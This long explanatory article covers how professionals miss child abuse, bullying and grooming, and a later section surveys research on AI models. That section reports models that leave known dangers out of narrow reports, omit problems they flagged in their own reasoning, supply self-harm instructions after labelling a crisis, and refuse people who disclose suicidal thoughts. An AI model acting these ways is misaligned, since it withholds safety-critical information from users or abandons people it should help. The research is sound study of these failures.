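The most common missed opportunity to recognise abuse in Letson's study was a visit for vomiting, which accounted for 38 of 120. Suppose that, of 100,000 infants, 30 suffer abusive head trauma and 10,000 see a doctor for vomiting. If missed visits for vomiting are as common among those 30 as in the study, about five of the 10,000 visits would be missed abuse. A doctor who suspected abuse at every such visit would be right about once in 2,000 times.

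However, some of the missed opportunities were probably real. Children with a missed medical opportunity were more likely than the others to have old bleeding around the brain (48% compared with 17%) and healing fractures, so someone had evidently been hurting many of them for a while.

The share missed also depends on the definition. *Fatal abusive head trauma cases* (Oral, Yagmur and colleagues, 2008) counted only children who had died after medical staff missed earlier abuse, so it found just three among 38 children with abusive head trauma (7.9%). Every such review leaves out children whose abuse nobody ever recognised. Counting them would raise the share missed by an unknown amount.

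Studies of diagnosed abuse can also be circular. If doctors diagnose abuse partly from a certain kind of bleeding, a study of diagnosed cases will find that abused children have it. *Medical findings and symptoms in infants*, a Swedish study covering 18 years, avoided this by including only infants whose shaking someone had witnessed or admitted. But witnesses can be wrong too, especially when one parent in a bitter separation accuses the other.

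Sheets's comparison is partly circular in a different way. An earlier injury counted only if it was suspicious, either because the baby couldn't yet pull up to stand or because the explanation was implausible. Parents who had not hurt their child would usually have a plausible explanation, so some of their children's bruises would not have counted.

### Judging cases before the outcome is known

Researchers can avoid hindsight by giving professionals cases without an outcome. For *Providers' Ability to Identify Sentinel Injuries Concerning for Physical Abuse in Infants* (2021), Eismann, Shapiro and colleagues gave 565 doctors, nurses, social workers and others eight short descriptions of injured infants under six months old and asked whether each injury called for an abuse evaluation. Of the respondents, 97% said yes for genital bruising, but only 77% did for an injury inside the mouth.

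The professionals also disagreed with each other. Their agreement across the eight cases had a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest among social workers (0.76) and lowest among nurse practitioners (0.48). A high kappa does not mean a group was right, since its members could all give the same wrong answer.

People who fill in a survey about signs of abuse are already thinking about abuse, so they probably recognise it better than they would at work. *Increased Vigilance, Training Needed to Identify Child Abuse in Infants* (Cincinnati Children's, 2021) reports that staff in Ohio emergency departments and urgent care clinics attached to children's hospitals evaluated for abuse fewer than half of infants up to six months old who had a visible injury. Some of these injuries may have been less suspicious than those described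 in surveys, or had a convincing explanation, so failure to recognise abuse may not account for the whole gap between survey answers and practice. Clinicians trained in paediatric emergency medicine evaluated such infants more often, which suggests that whether a baby is evaluated depends partly on who is on duty.

Whether a doctor tests a child for hidden injuries often depends on a general impression of the family. One remedy is to test routinely after certain injuries, which leaves less to the individual doctor's judgement. Lindberg, Beaty and colleagues make a case for this in *Testing for Abuse in Children With Sentinel Injuries*, a study of the records of 30,355 children with such injuries.

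### A rule for reading bruises

Pierce's team developed TEN-4-FACESp, a rule for deciding which bruises doctors should investigate further. It applies only to bruised children under four, and its name lists the items to check.

| Item | What counts |
|---|---|
| T: torso | A bruise on the chest, abdomen, back, buttocks or genital area |
| E: ear | A bruise on the ear |
| N: neck | A bruise on the neck |
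| 4: age | Any bruise anywhere on an infant aged 4.99 months or younger |
| F: frenulum | An injury to the fold of tissue that joins the lip or tongue to the mouth |
| A: angle of the jaw | A bruise at the back corner of the jaw |
| C: cheek | A bruise on the soft part of the cheek |
| E: eyelid | A bruise on the eyelid |
| S: subconjunctivae | Bleeding under the clear membrane over the white of the eye |
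| p: pattern | A bruise in the shape of a bite, a loop, a slap, a grip or several parallel lines |

One "yes" is enough for a positive result, which means that the child needs further evaluation. It is not a diagnosis of abuse.

Most items in the rule depend on where the bruise is. A child who falls usually bruises a bony part of the body, such as the forehead, chin or shin, while an adult who grabs or hits a child is more likely to bruise soft or sheltered places. The rule leaves out forehead bruises because they were common after accidents as well as in abused children. Patterned bruises distinguished the two groups especially well, appearing on 39% of the abused children and 0.6% of the others.

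The age item is there because a young baby can hardly move around and so has few ways to get a bruise. The researchers added frenulum injuries, although their statistical method hadn't selected them. Only 34 children had this injury, but two of them died.

To test the rule, research staff recorded every bruise on 2,161 children. A panel of nine experts then judged that 410 of the children had been abused and 1,713 had not, and set aside 38 unclear cases. The rule was positive for 392 of those judged abused, a sensitivity of 95.6% (in medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, not d′). It was negative for 1,492 of those judged not abused, a specificity of 87.1%, or a false-alarm rate of 12.9%.

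An older version, TEN-4, had only the torso, ear and neck items and a slightly lower age limit. On the same children, it had a hit rate of 80.7% and a false-alarm rate of 9.9%. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 2.15 for the old rule to 2.84 for the new one, and c fell from 0.21 to −0.29. The new rule therefore separates the two groups better and has a lower threshold for "yes". The researchers intended the lower threshold, and set their software to weight a missed case 20 times as heavily as a false alarm.

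The comparison is biased in favour of the new rule, because the researchers chose its items using the same children on whom they measured its accuracy. They corrected for this statistically and found only slightly lower figures, but a test on new children would be more convincing. The experts had also seen the records of each child's bruises before deciding whether the child was abused. If they already regarded a bruised ear as suspicious, the rule's measured accuracy would partly reflect agreement with their opinions. Leaving out the 38 unclear cases probably also raised that accuracy a little.

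The rule also depends on someone undressing the child and examining the whole body. The study required this for every child, but a busy doctor treating a cough may not do it. The rule does not apply to children without bruises. Bruises can be harder to see on dark skin, although the rule's accuracy did not vary much with skin tone among the children whose bruises the staff had found.

It is not clear how many doctors use such rules. According to *Variations in Guidelines for Diagnosis of Child Physical Abuse in High-Income Countries*, only two of 16 national or professional guidelines that defined suspicious injuries included even the older TEN-4 rule.

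### What a positive result means

A doctor with a positive result needs to know how likely it is that the child was abused. This is the rule's positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × prevalence) ÷ [(hit rate × prevalence) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))]

In the study, 19.3% of the children analysed had been abused, and the positive predictive value was 63.9%. Abuse is probably less common among bruised children in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers deliberately collected many suspected cases. The table shows how 1,000 bruised children would be classified at a prevalence of 19.3% and at two lower prevalences, if the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

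| | 19.3% abused | 5% abused | 1% abused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abused children | 193 | 50 | 10 |
| Abused children the rule catches | 185 | 48 | 9.6 |
| Abused children it misses | 8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| False alarms | 104 | 123 | 128 |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 28% | 7% |

At a prevalence of 1%, 13 of every 14 families the rule flags would have done nothing wrong, but the rule could still be useful. If missing an abused child is 20 times as bad as investigating an innocent family, investigating is worthwhile whenever the chance of abuse is above one in 21, or 4.8%. For families the rule flags, the chance is above that at all three prevalences. However, the ratio of 20 was a software setting and wasn't based on measurements of how much harm an investigation does.

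### Bruises on babies who cannot crawl

The rule counts any bruise on a baby under five months as a positive result, so it can't distinguish between bruised babies of that age. Its positive predictive value for them is the share who were abused, and researchers disagree about that figure.

Bilson and Talia's main criticism in *Bruises in Premobile Infants* (2022) is that official guidance in England wrongly treats accidental bruises in premobile babies as very rare.

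In one study, British parents checked their babies for bruises every week. At the first check, 1.3% of babies who couldn't yet roll over had an accidental bruise, as did 10.9% of those who could roll but not crawl. Over an average of 7.6 checks, 27% of the babies had at least one. A nursery worker who sees the same baby every day will therefore quite often find an accidental bruise.

Using the lowest published rate of accidental bruising, 0.6%, Bilson and Talia estimate that about 1,960 English babies under six months have an accidental bruise on any given day. In a year, only 410 babies of that age started a child protection plan for physical abuse, or 1.1 a day. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes every baby with a bruise that day and the second only new cases. But if each of those 410 babies had a bruise that lasted ten days, about 11 would have one on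 any given day, less than 1% of all bruised babies. If the authorities knew of only a tenth of the abuse, the share would be about 5%.

By the 20-to-1 standard, investigating every bruised baby would not be worthwhile at the lower figure and only just worthwhile at the higher one. In Pierce's hospital study, 47% of the bruised infants under one whom the experts could classify were abused, though the researchers had sought out suspected cases. The likelihood that a given bruise came from abuse can therefore be quite different in an emergency department than at a nursery.

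Hindsight has influenced the English procedures. Thirty-five of the protocols that Bilson and Talia read cited official reviews of serious cases in which staff had underestimated a bruise before a worse injury. Most of these protocols used the reviews to justify taking the decision away from front-line staff. In seven local authorities, the procedure appeared to require a formal child protection investigation for every bruised baby. But reviews of serious cases cover the bruises that someone overlooked before a worse injury, not the thousands that no serious harm followed. Bilson and Talia consulted four sets of parents who had been through investigations. None turned out to have harmed their child, but one family had had a child taken away.

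### Teachers and bullying

Teachers, too, may see bullying without recognising it. Two children wrestling on a playground may be friends, and a bully who is caught can say they were only playing. Education Week (1997) reported that nearly all research on bullying had found a wide gap between how much pupils endured and how much their teachers perceived.

Wendy Craig and Debra Pepler filmed children at school, who wore small wireless microphones, and compared what happened with how adults responded. *How Peers Influence Bullying* (2007), a summary by the Canadian research network PREVNet, explains that earlier researchers had relied too much on questionnaires. It also reports that in a later study, teachers intervened in about one in six bullying episodes on the playground and one in five in the classroom.

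Teachers may still have noticed some of the other five in six episodes. They may have mistaken them for games, or recognised them and left the children to sort them out. Other children were present at most episodes and could hardly have missed them, yet they seldom intervened either. The researchers also had an advantage over the teachers because they could hear every insult and replay the film.

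Distance is probably not the whole explanation, because teachers did only slightly better in the classroom, where they are much closer to the children. But classroom bullying may be quieter.

### Grooming before and after the outcome is known

Grooming is how some abusers gain a child's trust, and often the family's, before sexually abusing the child. They may give presents, offer to babysit or look for time alone with the child. Kind relatives and dedicated sports coaches do the same things, so a colleague can see all of this and have no reason to suspect abuse.

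Georgia Winters and Elizabeth Jeglic (2016) tested whether knowing the outcome makes grooming look more obvious. People read a description of an adult's behaviour towards a child, and only some learned that the adult later abused the child. Those who knew the outcome thought the abuse was more predictable. In related work, Winters and Jeglic found that people who did not know the outcome were poor at recognising grooming from such descriptions.

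These readers had an easier task than a real colleague would, because the description put the relevant behaviour on one page. At a sports club, the same acts might be spread over a year, among hundreds of ordinary ones.

Suppose that one coach in 100 is an abuser, and that 80% of abusers and 20% of other coaches give children presents. Then only about 4% of the coaches who give presents would be abusers. A club could reasonably forbid coaches from being alone with a child, but it would be wrong to conclude from the presents that a coach was an abuser. After an arrest, people will remember the presents and ask why nobody spoke up.

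### Suspecting abuse without reporting it

Emalee Flaherty and colleagues (2008) studied how often doctors and other primary care clinicians report abuse they suspect. The 434 clinicians recorded about 15,000 visits for childhood injuries and estimated how likely it was that abuse had caused each injury. They had some suspicion in 1,683 cases but reported only 95 of them (6%) to child protective services.

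The 6% reporting rate makes the problem look worse than it was, because "some suspicion" included injuries that the clinician thought were probably accidents. Clinicians reported 73% of the injuries they considered likely or very likely to be abuse, and 24% of those they considered possible abuse. They made 95 reports in total, which implies that fewer than 400 of the 1,683 injuries seemed even possibly due to abuse. The clearest failure is that clinicians did not report 27% of the injuries they considered likely or very likely to be abuse.

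Clinicians were less likely to report families they knew, especially those they thought well of. This can be sensible, since a family doctor knows things that an emergency doctor doesn't, but it also helps abusers who are pleasant at appointments. Clinicians were more likely to report when a bruise had a telltale pattern, when the parents had delayed seeking care or when their explanation did not fit the injury.

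In a follow-up, five experts reviewed 111 of the visits. They agreed with the clinicians in 81% of cases about whether an injury was suspicious. Measured against what the experts would have reported, the clinicians had a hit rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. These rates give a d′ of 2.2 and a c of 0.64, so the clinicians were good at picking out the cases that experts would report but needed a lot of evidence before reporting one. However, the experts judged each case from what the clinician had written down, so they couldn't know about a bruise the clinician had overlooked.

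Professionals elsewhere also do not always report their suspicions. In a survey of 177 Swedish general practitioners and trainees, 20% said they had at some point suspected abuse and not reported it, although the law required them to. Uncertainty was one of the main reasons. *Child physical abuse* describes a 2019 survey of Finnish dentists and dental nurses, in which 50.3% had at some time suspected abuse or neglect but only 26.9% had ever made a referral to child welfare services.

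Even a report may not protect the child, because the people who receive it also have to recognise the abuse. For 14 of the children in Letson and colleagues' study, the earlier missed opportunities were all with child protective services.

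## What AI models leave out when given a narrow task

Narrow tasks, such as checking a scan for one condition, lead professionals to miss things, and people now give AI models the same kind of task. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can leave out a serious danger that was in the material, even though they don't get tired or look away.

### A nodule and nothing else

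Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each contained a lung nodule and something much more urgent, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a lung can quickly kill the patient. Four models received every description with three different instructions:

- Open: report all clinically significant findings.
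- Focused: provide a detailed work-up of the nodule.
- Strict: report only the nodule and do not mention anything else.

Shin's measure, the inattentional gap, compares a model's answers to the same item:

gap = report under the open instruction − report under the narrow instruction

An answer scores 1 if it mentions the danger and 0 if it doesn't. Shin averages the gap over the items where the model mentioned the danger under the open instruction. That instruction serves the same purpose as the full-attention trial in experiments on people, because it shows whether the model can pick out the danger.

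A second experiment used 12 chest images with a yellow star or a faint disc pasted onto the lung. The models had to either count the pairs of ribs or describe everything they could see, including anything unexpected. The table shows how often they mentioned the danger or the star.

| | Danger, open | Danger, focused | Danger, strict | Star, counting ribs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
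| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% | 50% |

When the models described the images freely, they mentioned the star 79–96% of the time. Shin also tested 11 images with nothing pasted on them. No model reported an object while counting ribs, but in free descriptions GPT-4o reported one that wasn't there 36% of the time, and the Claude models did so up to 18% of the time. Some of the hits in free descriptions may therefore have been correct by chance. Even so, every model could distinguish images with the star from those without it, with a d′ between 1.38 and 2.32.

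The gap can overstate the instruction's effect when a model is unreliable. Suppose a model mentions a faint disc 80% of the time, at random, whatever the instruction. Among the images where it mentioned the disc under the open instruction, it would still omit the disc 20% of the time under the narrow one. The gap would be 0.20 even though the instruction had no effect. This matters little for the scan descriptions, where open reporting was almost perfect, and it can't explain why the two GPT models never mentioned the star while counting. It could account for part of the Claude models' gap with the images.

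Shin found a weaker effect in 36 driving scenes, where the models had to report on the vehicle ahead while another hazard was present. The effect may have been weaker because the driving hazards were easier to notice.

### Larger models

Shin then gave 24 of the scan descriptions to larger models from three companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the danger in 0–9% of its narrow reports, GPT-5 in none, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83–96%. In one reply, Claude described the danger as something it could not "ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". It still reported 96% of the dangers when Shin forbade it to mention other findings and warned that doing so would count as failure.

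The GPT-5 result is the least certain of the three. GPT-5 often reached its token limit while reasoning and returned no answer, which left only nine usable comparisons for the focused instruction and 21 for the strict one. It never mentioned the other finding in the nine focused comparisons, but with so few, the true rate could still be as high as 34%. The missing answers may also have differed from the rest, since GPT-5 could have reasoned longest in the cases where its reasoning covered whether to mention the other finding.

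The exact percentages are uncertain for other reasons too. Shin worked alone and built the 64 descriptions by combining eight nodules with eight dangers, so they are not 64 independent cases. Allowing for this, Claude Haiku's 53% could be anywhere from 33% to 73%. Two AI models judged the answers but read only the first 1,500 characters of each, so a warning at the end of a long answer would have counted as an omission. When Shin repeated the focused test three weeks later and had the judges read whole answers, the two GPT-4o models still mentioned the danger only 19–20% of the time, though this was about twice as often as before.

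All of these models now have successors, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which may behave differently. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested several newer models on mental health questions, though not on hidden dangers. The models advised clinicians to consult a professional less often than they advised patients or caregivers to, by 54 percentage points for Claude Fable 5, 39 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 27 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference is sensible, since clinicians are already professionals, but it means that what newer models include still depends heavily on how the user presents the request.

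### A second model as a check

Shin also tested whether a second model could catch what the first left out. GPT-4o mini wrote narrow reports on 24 descriptions and mentioned none of the dangers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original description and was told to flag any critical finding missing from the report. It caught all 24. On 24 matched descriptions with no danger in them, it raised three false alerts, none of which reported an invented emergency. One was an objection to how the report had classified the nodule, and the other two were about reassuring details the report had left out.

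The perfect score is less impressive than it seems, because the second model was in effect answering the open question, which all four models had already answered almost perfectly. A user could get much the same result by asking the open question from the start. A separate check does keep the focused report short.

False alerts would matter more in ordinary use, where dangers are rarer than in the experiment. If ten of 1,000 descriptions contained a danger, a checker with these rates would catch all ten and raise about 124 false alerts, so only about one alert in 13 would point to a real danger. With so few test cases, the true false-alert rate could be from 3% to 32%.

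### Blindness or obedience

It is odd to call a model blind for mentioning only the nodule when it was told to mention nothing else. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction, since the experimenter told them to count passes. Shin also cites a case in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity after being asked to rule out a melanoma. On this view, an instruction is how a person or a model acquires an attentional set.

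The people who missed the gorilla said they hadn't seen it, and nobody had told them not to mention it. A model that leaves a danger out of its report, by contrast, may have recognised it, and Shin measured only the final report, which can't show whether this happened. Asking the model afterwards wouldn't settle the question either, because it can still reread the description.

Some of Shin's own results suggest that the models leave the danger out rather than fail to notice it. In another experiment, the models answered one, two or three questions about the nodule. They hardly ever mentioned the danger when given one question, but Claude Haiku mentioned it 88% of the time when given three. If the extra questions had used up limited attention, as a harder counting task seems to do in people, the models should have mentioned the danger less often. But the answers also grew from an average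 of 189 characters to 1,046, which left more room for a warning. Length isn't the whole explanation, though, because the GPT models never mentioned the danger however many questions they answered.

The focused instruction is the fairest test because it didn't forbid anything. A radiologist who reported thoroughly on a nodule but left out a collapsed lung could hardly be excused because nobody had asked about it. The omission is a failure whether or not the model recognised the danger, but the remedy differs. A model that recognised the danger needs to learn when to speak up, while one that missed it needs to go over the material again with a broader question.

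### Problems in the reasoning but not in the answer

Models that write out their reasoning give researchers some evidence about the steps before the final answer. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models 654 images, each with a request that looked reasonable but had something wrong with it. The requested object might be missing, the request might fit several objects, the facts in the image might contradict each other, or the task might be impossible or risky. One shopping page, for instance, named one lipstick brand in the title and another in the table of details.

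OpenAI's o3 pointed out the problem in 31% of cases. When the researchers asked about it directly, for example whether the page contained a contradiction, o3 was right 83% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 35% and 65%.

The direct questions make some models look more capable than they were. The questions were yes-or-no, and the totals imply that the right answer was the same for every image in a category. A model that always answered "no" would have got every missing object right and every contradiction wrong. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL, came close, scoring 96% on missing objects and 3% on contradictions. o3 scored at least 75% in every category, so a tendency to answer "yes" or "no" can't explain its result. GPT-4o recognised only 29% of the contradictions when asked directly, so it probably left some of them unmentioned because it failed to detect them.

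The researchers then told the models to write their reasoning in one part of the reply and the answer in another. GPT-4o identified the problem in its reasoning in 40.9% of cases but mentioned it in its answer in only 17.7%. The gap for o3 was about 15 percentage points. Leaving out a problem the model had already identified is hard to describe as blindness. However, both parts belonged to the same reply, and GPT-4o's answers mentioned problems only half as often in this format as in the ordinary one, perhaps because it had already raised them in the reasoning.

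Telling both models to be cautious and question the request raised their scores by about 15 points. Requiring them to ask the user a question before answering raised o3's score to over 94% and GPT-4o's to over 96%. But every image contained a problem, so the experiment can't show how often a model required to ask questions would ask pointless ones.

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, studied requests that are dangerous only when combined with a picture. In their main example, the picture shows a bleach-based disinfectant and an acidic toilet cleaner, and the user wants help cleaning the bathroom with both. Mixing the two releases chlorine gas, yet many models just work out the quantities. If the user writes only "follow the instructions on the labels", it is unclear whether they mean to mix the products, and the safest response is to ask.

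Cai and colleagues trained a model to ask when a combined score for uncertainty and risk passed a threshold. Its average safety score was 83, compared with 76 for their earlier method. It also refused harmless requests about half as often on a separate test, so it had become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, not just more cautious. But with the default settings, a model that is confident enough in a wrong assumption will never ask, however high the risk score.

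### Things that are missing

Sometimes the sign of harm is something missing, such as a deleted safety check or a clause dropped from a contract. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find such gaps. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing.

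Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of listed lines that were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71 out of 100 overall and 31 on code. When the researchers instead inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 at finding them. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 36% on average. The researchers suggest that the mechanism these models use to relate parts of a text to each other has no text to act on where a line is missing.

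This failure differs from the inattentional gap because the models had been told exactly what to look for, so a broader instruction would not have helped. The failure is easy to fix when the original is available, because an ordinary file-comparison program finds every missing line and many newer models can run one. But usually there is no original. Someone reading a medical record, for example, has to know that it should contain an allergy check before they can notice that it doesn't.

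### Detecting moral content on request

A model may also miss moral content when its task is to identify it. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, had models label tweets and Reddit comments by the moral concerns they expressed, such as care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The models missed 54–89% of the Reddit comments about loyalty, 70–90% of those about sanctity, and 32–48% of those about care, the concern closest to harm.

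They did much better at judging whether a comment had any moral content. The next table compares two of them with a smaller specialised model that the researchers trained on labelled examples. The last two columns are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates.

| Any moral content, Reddit | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 37% | 1.26 | −0.29 |
| o4-mini | 59% | 20% | 1.08 | 0.32 |
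| Specialised model trained on Reddit | 78% | 23% | 1.52 | −0.01 |
| Specialised model trained on tweets | 69% | 25% | 1.19 | 0.09 |

o4-mini missed more than twice as many moral comments as Claude did, but mostly because it had a stricter criterion. Its sensitivity was only slightly lower. Skórski and Landowska conclude that special training beats prompting, but the advantage on Reddit disappeared when the training examples came from Twitter. On tweets, the specialised model trained on Reddit was slightly ahead of Claude, with a d′ of 1.59 against 1.47.

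The way comments were labelled also makes the miss rates look worse. A comment counted as moral if just one annotator thought it was, so some of the models' "misses" were probably comments that most people would have called neutral.

Moral demands can be harder to spot because people often leave them unstated. In Becker, Sommer and colleagues' *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of German texts, 47% of moral demands were implicit. One passage says that women still earn less than men although the constitution guarantees equality, and leaves the reader to conclude that employers should pay them equally. When the researchers tested language models on these texts, detailed instructions helped more than worked examples or requests for explanations, so part of the difficulty was probably knowing what counts as a moral argument. People also found the task hard. Two trained readers agreed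 with a kappa of 0.71 on which passages made a moral argument. When experts rechecked test-set passages that earlier readers had labeled neutral, they reclassified 278.

Irrelevant detail might make moral features harder to find, as it does in real life. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models and a group of ordinary people to list what mattered morally in 12 short cases from earlier research. Hundreds of other people then compared the lists in pairs, and preferred four of the models' lists to the human ones. The researchers repeated this with 12 new cases, in which they had removed morally loaded words and buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. This time three of the six models did worse than people and none did better. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41% of comparisons with a human answer.

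The human answers had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of about five for each case. But they did the same in the first experiment, where most of the models still won, so this can't explain the reversal. The experiment also can't show whether the irrelevant details, the plainer language or the unfamiliar cases caused the reversal.

Several of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion a year later in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight newer models 1,000 moral cases, first on their own and then with irrelevant stories, details or chat histories added. They measured how similar in meaning each model's two lists of moral features were. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57–0.69 for lists about unrelated cases.

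This test could easily overlook a single missing harm. Suppose a model lists five features for the plain case, and four have matches in the second list with a similarity of 0.86. If the fifth is missing from the second list and its nearest match scores only 0.61, the average is still 0.81. A model that gave the same vague list every time would also pass, as the researchers point out. Because they asked for the moral features directly, the test can't show whether a model would mention one while doing something else.

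### Models and clinicians on the same cases

Researchers have compared AI models with clinicians more often on suicide risk than on abuse, mostly using models that are now old. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, cite a study on predicting suicide plans. GPT-4 identified 62% of the cases with a plan and clinicians identified 53%, but GPT-4's positive answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 70% for clinicians. For every 100 people with a plan, GPT-4 would find 62 and raise about 41 false alarms, while clinicians would find 53 and raise about 23. GPT-4 may therefore have answered "yes" more readily without being any better at distinguishing people with a plan from those without one.

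*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a 2026 review, describes written case studies, including one on suicide, in which GPT models did as well as professionals or better. Another 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found that chatbots handled very low and very high risk adequately but did badly in between. In one study of veterans, three chatbots rated the most urgent cases as less serious than mental health professionals did, and the least urgent ones as more serious. Changing the criterion would correct one of those errors but worsen the other. GPT-4o also recommended hospital for every veteran, whatever the risk.

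Some comparisons test a different skill from noticing harm. In a study summarised in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, three models judged the suitability of replies to a suicidal person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than trained mental health professionals, ChatGPT-4o about as well as counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about as well as untrained school staff. All three rated the replies as more suitable than experts did. The models were told that the person was suicidal, so these scores don't measure whether they would have noticed.

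The choice of cases can also favour the models. *Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage* (Thotapalli, Yilanli and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 models with clinicians on 22 psychiatric emergency cases first drafted with ChatGPT. The relevant facts may be clearer in such cases than in a telephone call from a frightened parent.

*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (2026) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on cases based on people's own experiences. The models detected partner violence and substance misuse well but had more trouble with suicidal thoughts. Their answers were compared with how serious the people themselves considered their situation, not with a clinician's judgement. Evidence on child abuse is thinner still. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Artificial intelligence improves accuracy in estimating child abuse* (2025) reports that a machine-learning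 model estimated rates of physical abuse in emergency departments better than diagnostic codes did. Better estimates are useful for statistics, but they don't show whether the model would recognise an abused child whom a doctor had missed.

### Indirect signs of distress

In most of these comparisons, the model's task was to assess risk. But someone in trouble may ask for help with something practical and only hint at how they feel. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested this with pairs of simulated conversations, in which the user's delusions or dangerous plans were explicit in one and implied in the other. The models averaged 2.89 for safety interventions when the danger was explicit and 1.55 when it was implied. They were also more likely to go along with the delusion or help with something harmful when it was implied. Each pair told the same story, so the topic is unlikely to explain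 the difference.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a conversation in which a user sets up automatic payments for the utility bills, writes down passwords and puts documents in a folder for a niece. The models praised this as practical and responsible, but the researchers had written the user as someone preparing for suicide. Most people who put their affairs in order are not suicidal, but a model could still ask a gentle question, especially if the person had sounded hopeless earlier in the conversation.

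A model may give a bad reply even when it can recognise the danger. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that models could correctly label a message as a crisis and still give a neutral, technically accurate answer when the user asked about methods of self-harm. One model, Grok 4 Fast, often added a brief "be careful" and then supplied the instructions. Like GPT-4o's reasoning about contradictory images, the label shows that the model could recognise the problem. But the researchers asked for the label, and the model might not have classified the message as a crisis if it had only been answering the question.

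Models can also make the opposite mistake. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines cases in which a person discloses suicidal thoughts and the model refuses to continue, as though the person had asked for something forbidden. Suicide prevention guidance recommends acknowledging the person's distress, staying in the conversation and connecting them with support, and a bare refusal does none of these.

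## What human performance implies for expectations of an AI assistant

In one study, two thirds of the radiologists who were marking lung nodules missed a large breast tumour in the same scan. It still looks inexcusable when an AI model writes a thorough report on a nodule and leaves out a collapsed lung. Whether results like the radiologists' excuse the model depends on what people can fairly expect of an assistant. Intuition is a poor guide to that, because most people also expect too much of human observers.

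### What people believe they would notice

*What People Believe about How Memory Works* (Simons and Chabris, 2011) reports the telephone survey in which about 78% of Americans agreed that people generally notice unexpected things while attending to something else. Of 16 professors who had studied memory for more than ten years, 13 disagreed with the same statement. More educated people were less likely to believe the survey's five mistaken statements about memory, such as that it works like a video camera, but education made no difference to the belief about noticing. Among people who had been to graduate school, 83% held it.

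In *The visual metacognition questionnaire* (2008), Levin and Angelone asked people about their intuitions about vision. *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic* reports that 88% predicted they would have noticed the gorilla in the basketball film, whereas 42% of the original viewers did. The 42% appears to come from 12 people, so the true rate could be from about 15% to 72%, though even 72% is well below 88%.

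Cullen, Paterson and colleagues (2024), in *A survey of what legal populations believe and know about inattentional blindness*, gave six short scenarios to 94 Australian police officers, 98 lawyers, 99 psychology students and 100 other members of the public. Each scenario resembled a published experiment, and participants said whether the person in it would notice the event.

| Scenario | Said the person would notice (range across the four groups) | Noticed in the original experiment |
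|---|---|---|
| Camera operator, someone leaving a package | 71–84% | 39% |
| Radiologist, foreign object in a scan | 95–96% | 17–22% |
| Runner chasing someone, assault nearby | 35–57% | 46% |
| Driver, woman with a pushchair | 69–86% | 68% |
| Pilot, sudden descent | 88–98% | 58% |
| Police officer, gun on the dashboard | 86–92% | 53% |

Cullen and colleagues point out that the two columns measure different things. If everyone thought that 55% of pilots would notice the descent, everyone should answer "yes", and the first column would show 100%. By this reasoning, "yes" was the better guess for the driver, the pilot and the police officer. It was clearly the wrong guess for the camera operator and the radiologist, although the radiologist's scenario combined two experiments, one of which used a gorilla. People were least confident about the runner. The surveys therefore show that people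 often expect too much, but not by how much.

People who overestimate how much others notice can end up accusing them of lying. Cullen and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock jurors read about a man who said he had not seen a fight; 26% thought he had acted negligently, and 53% thought he had in fact seen it. In a similar real case, a Boston jury convicted Kenneth Conley of lying about what he had seen.

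Suppose a juror thinks that 90% of people would notice a fight near their path, and that a fifth of those who noticed would deny it. If a witness denies seeing the fight, the juror should conclude that there is a 64% chance the witness is lying. If only 35% of people notice, as in the night-time jogging experiment, the chance falls to 10%, even with the same assumption about how honest people are.

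People could make the same mistake about an AI model by assuming it saw the danger and hid it. Some models do identify a problem while reasoning and then leave it out of the answer, but Shin says the omissions in the scan reports don't appear to be meant to conceal anything.

### Judging a miss after the harm is known

Someone who investigates a missed harm usually already knows the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff, the psychologist whose 1975 experiments began this research, called it the "knew-it-all-along" effect, according to *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*.

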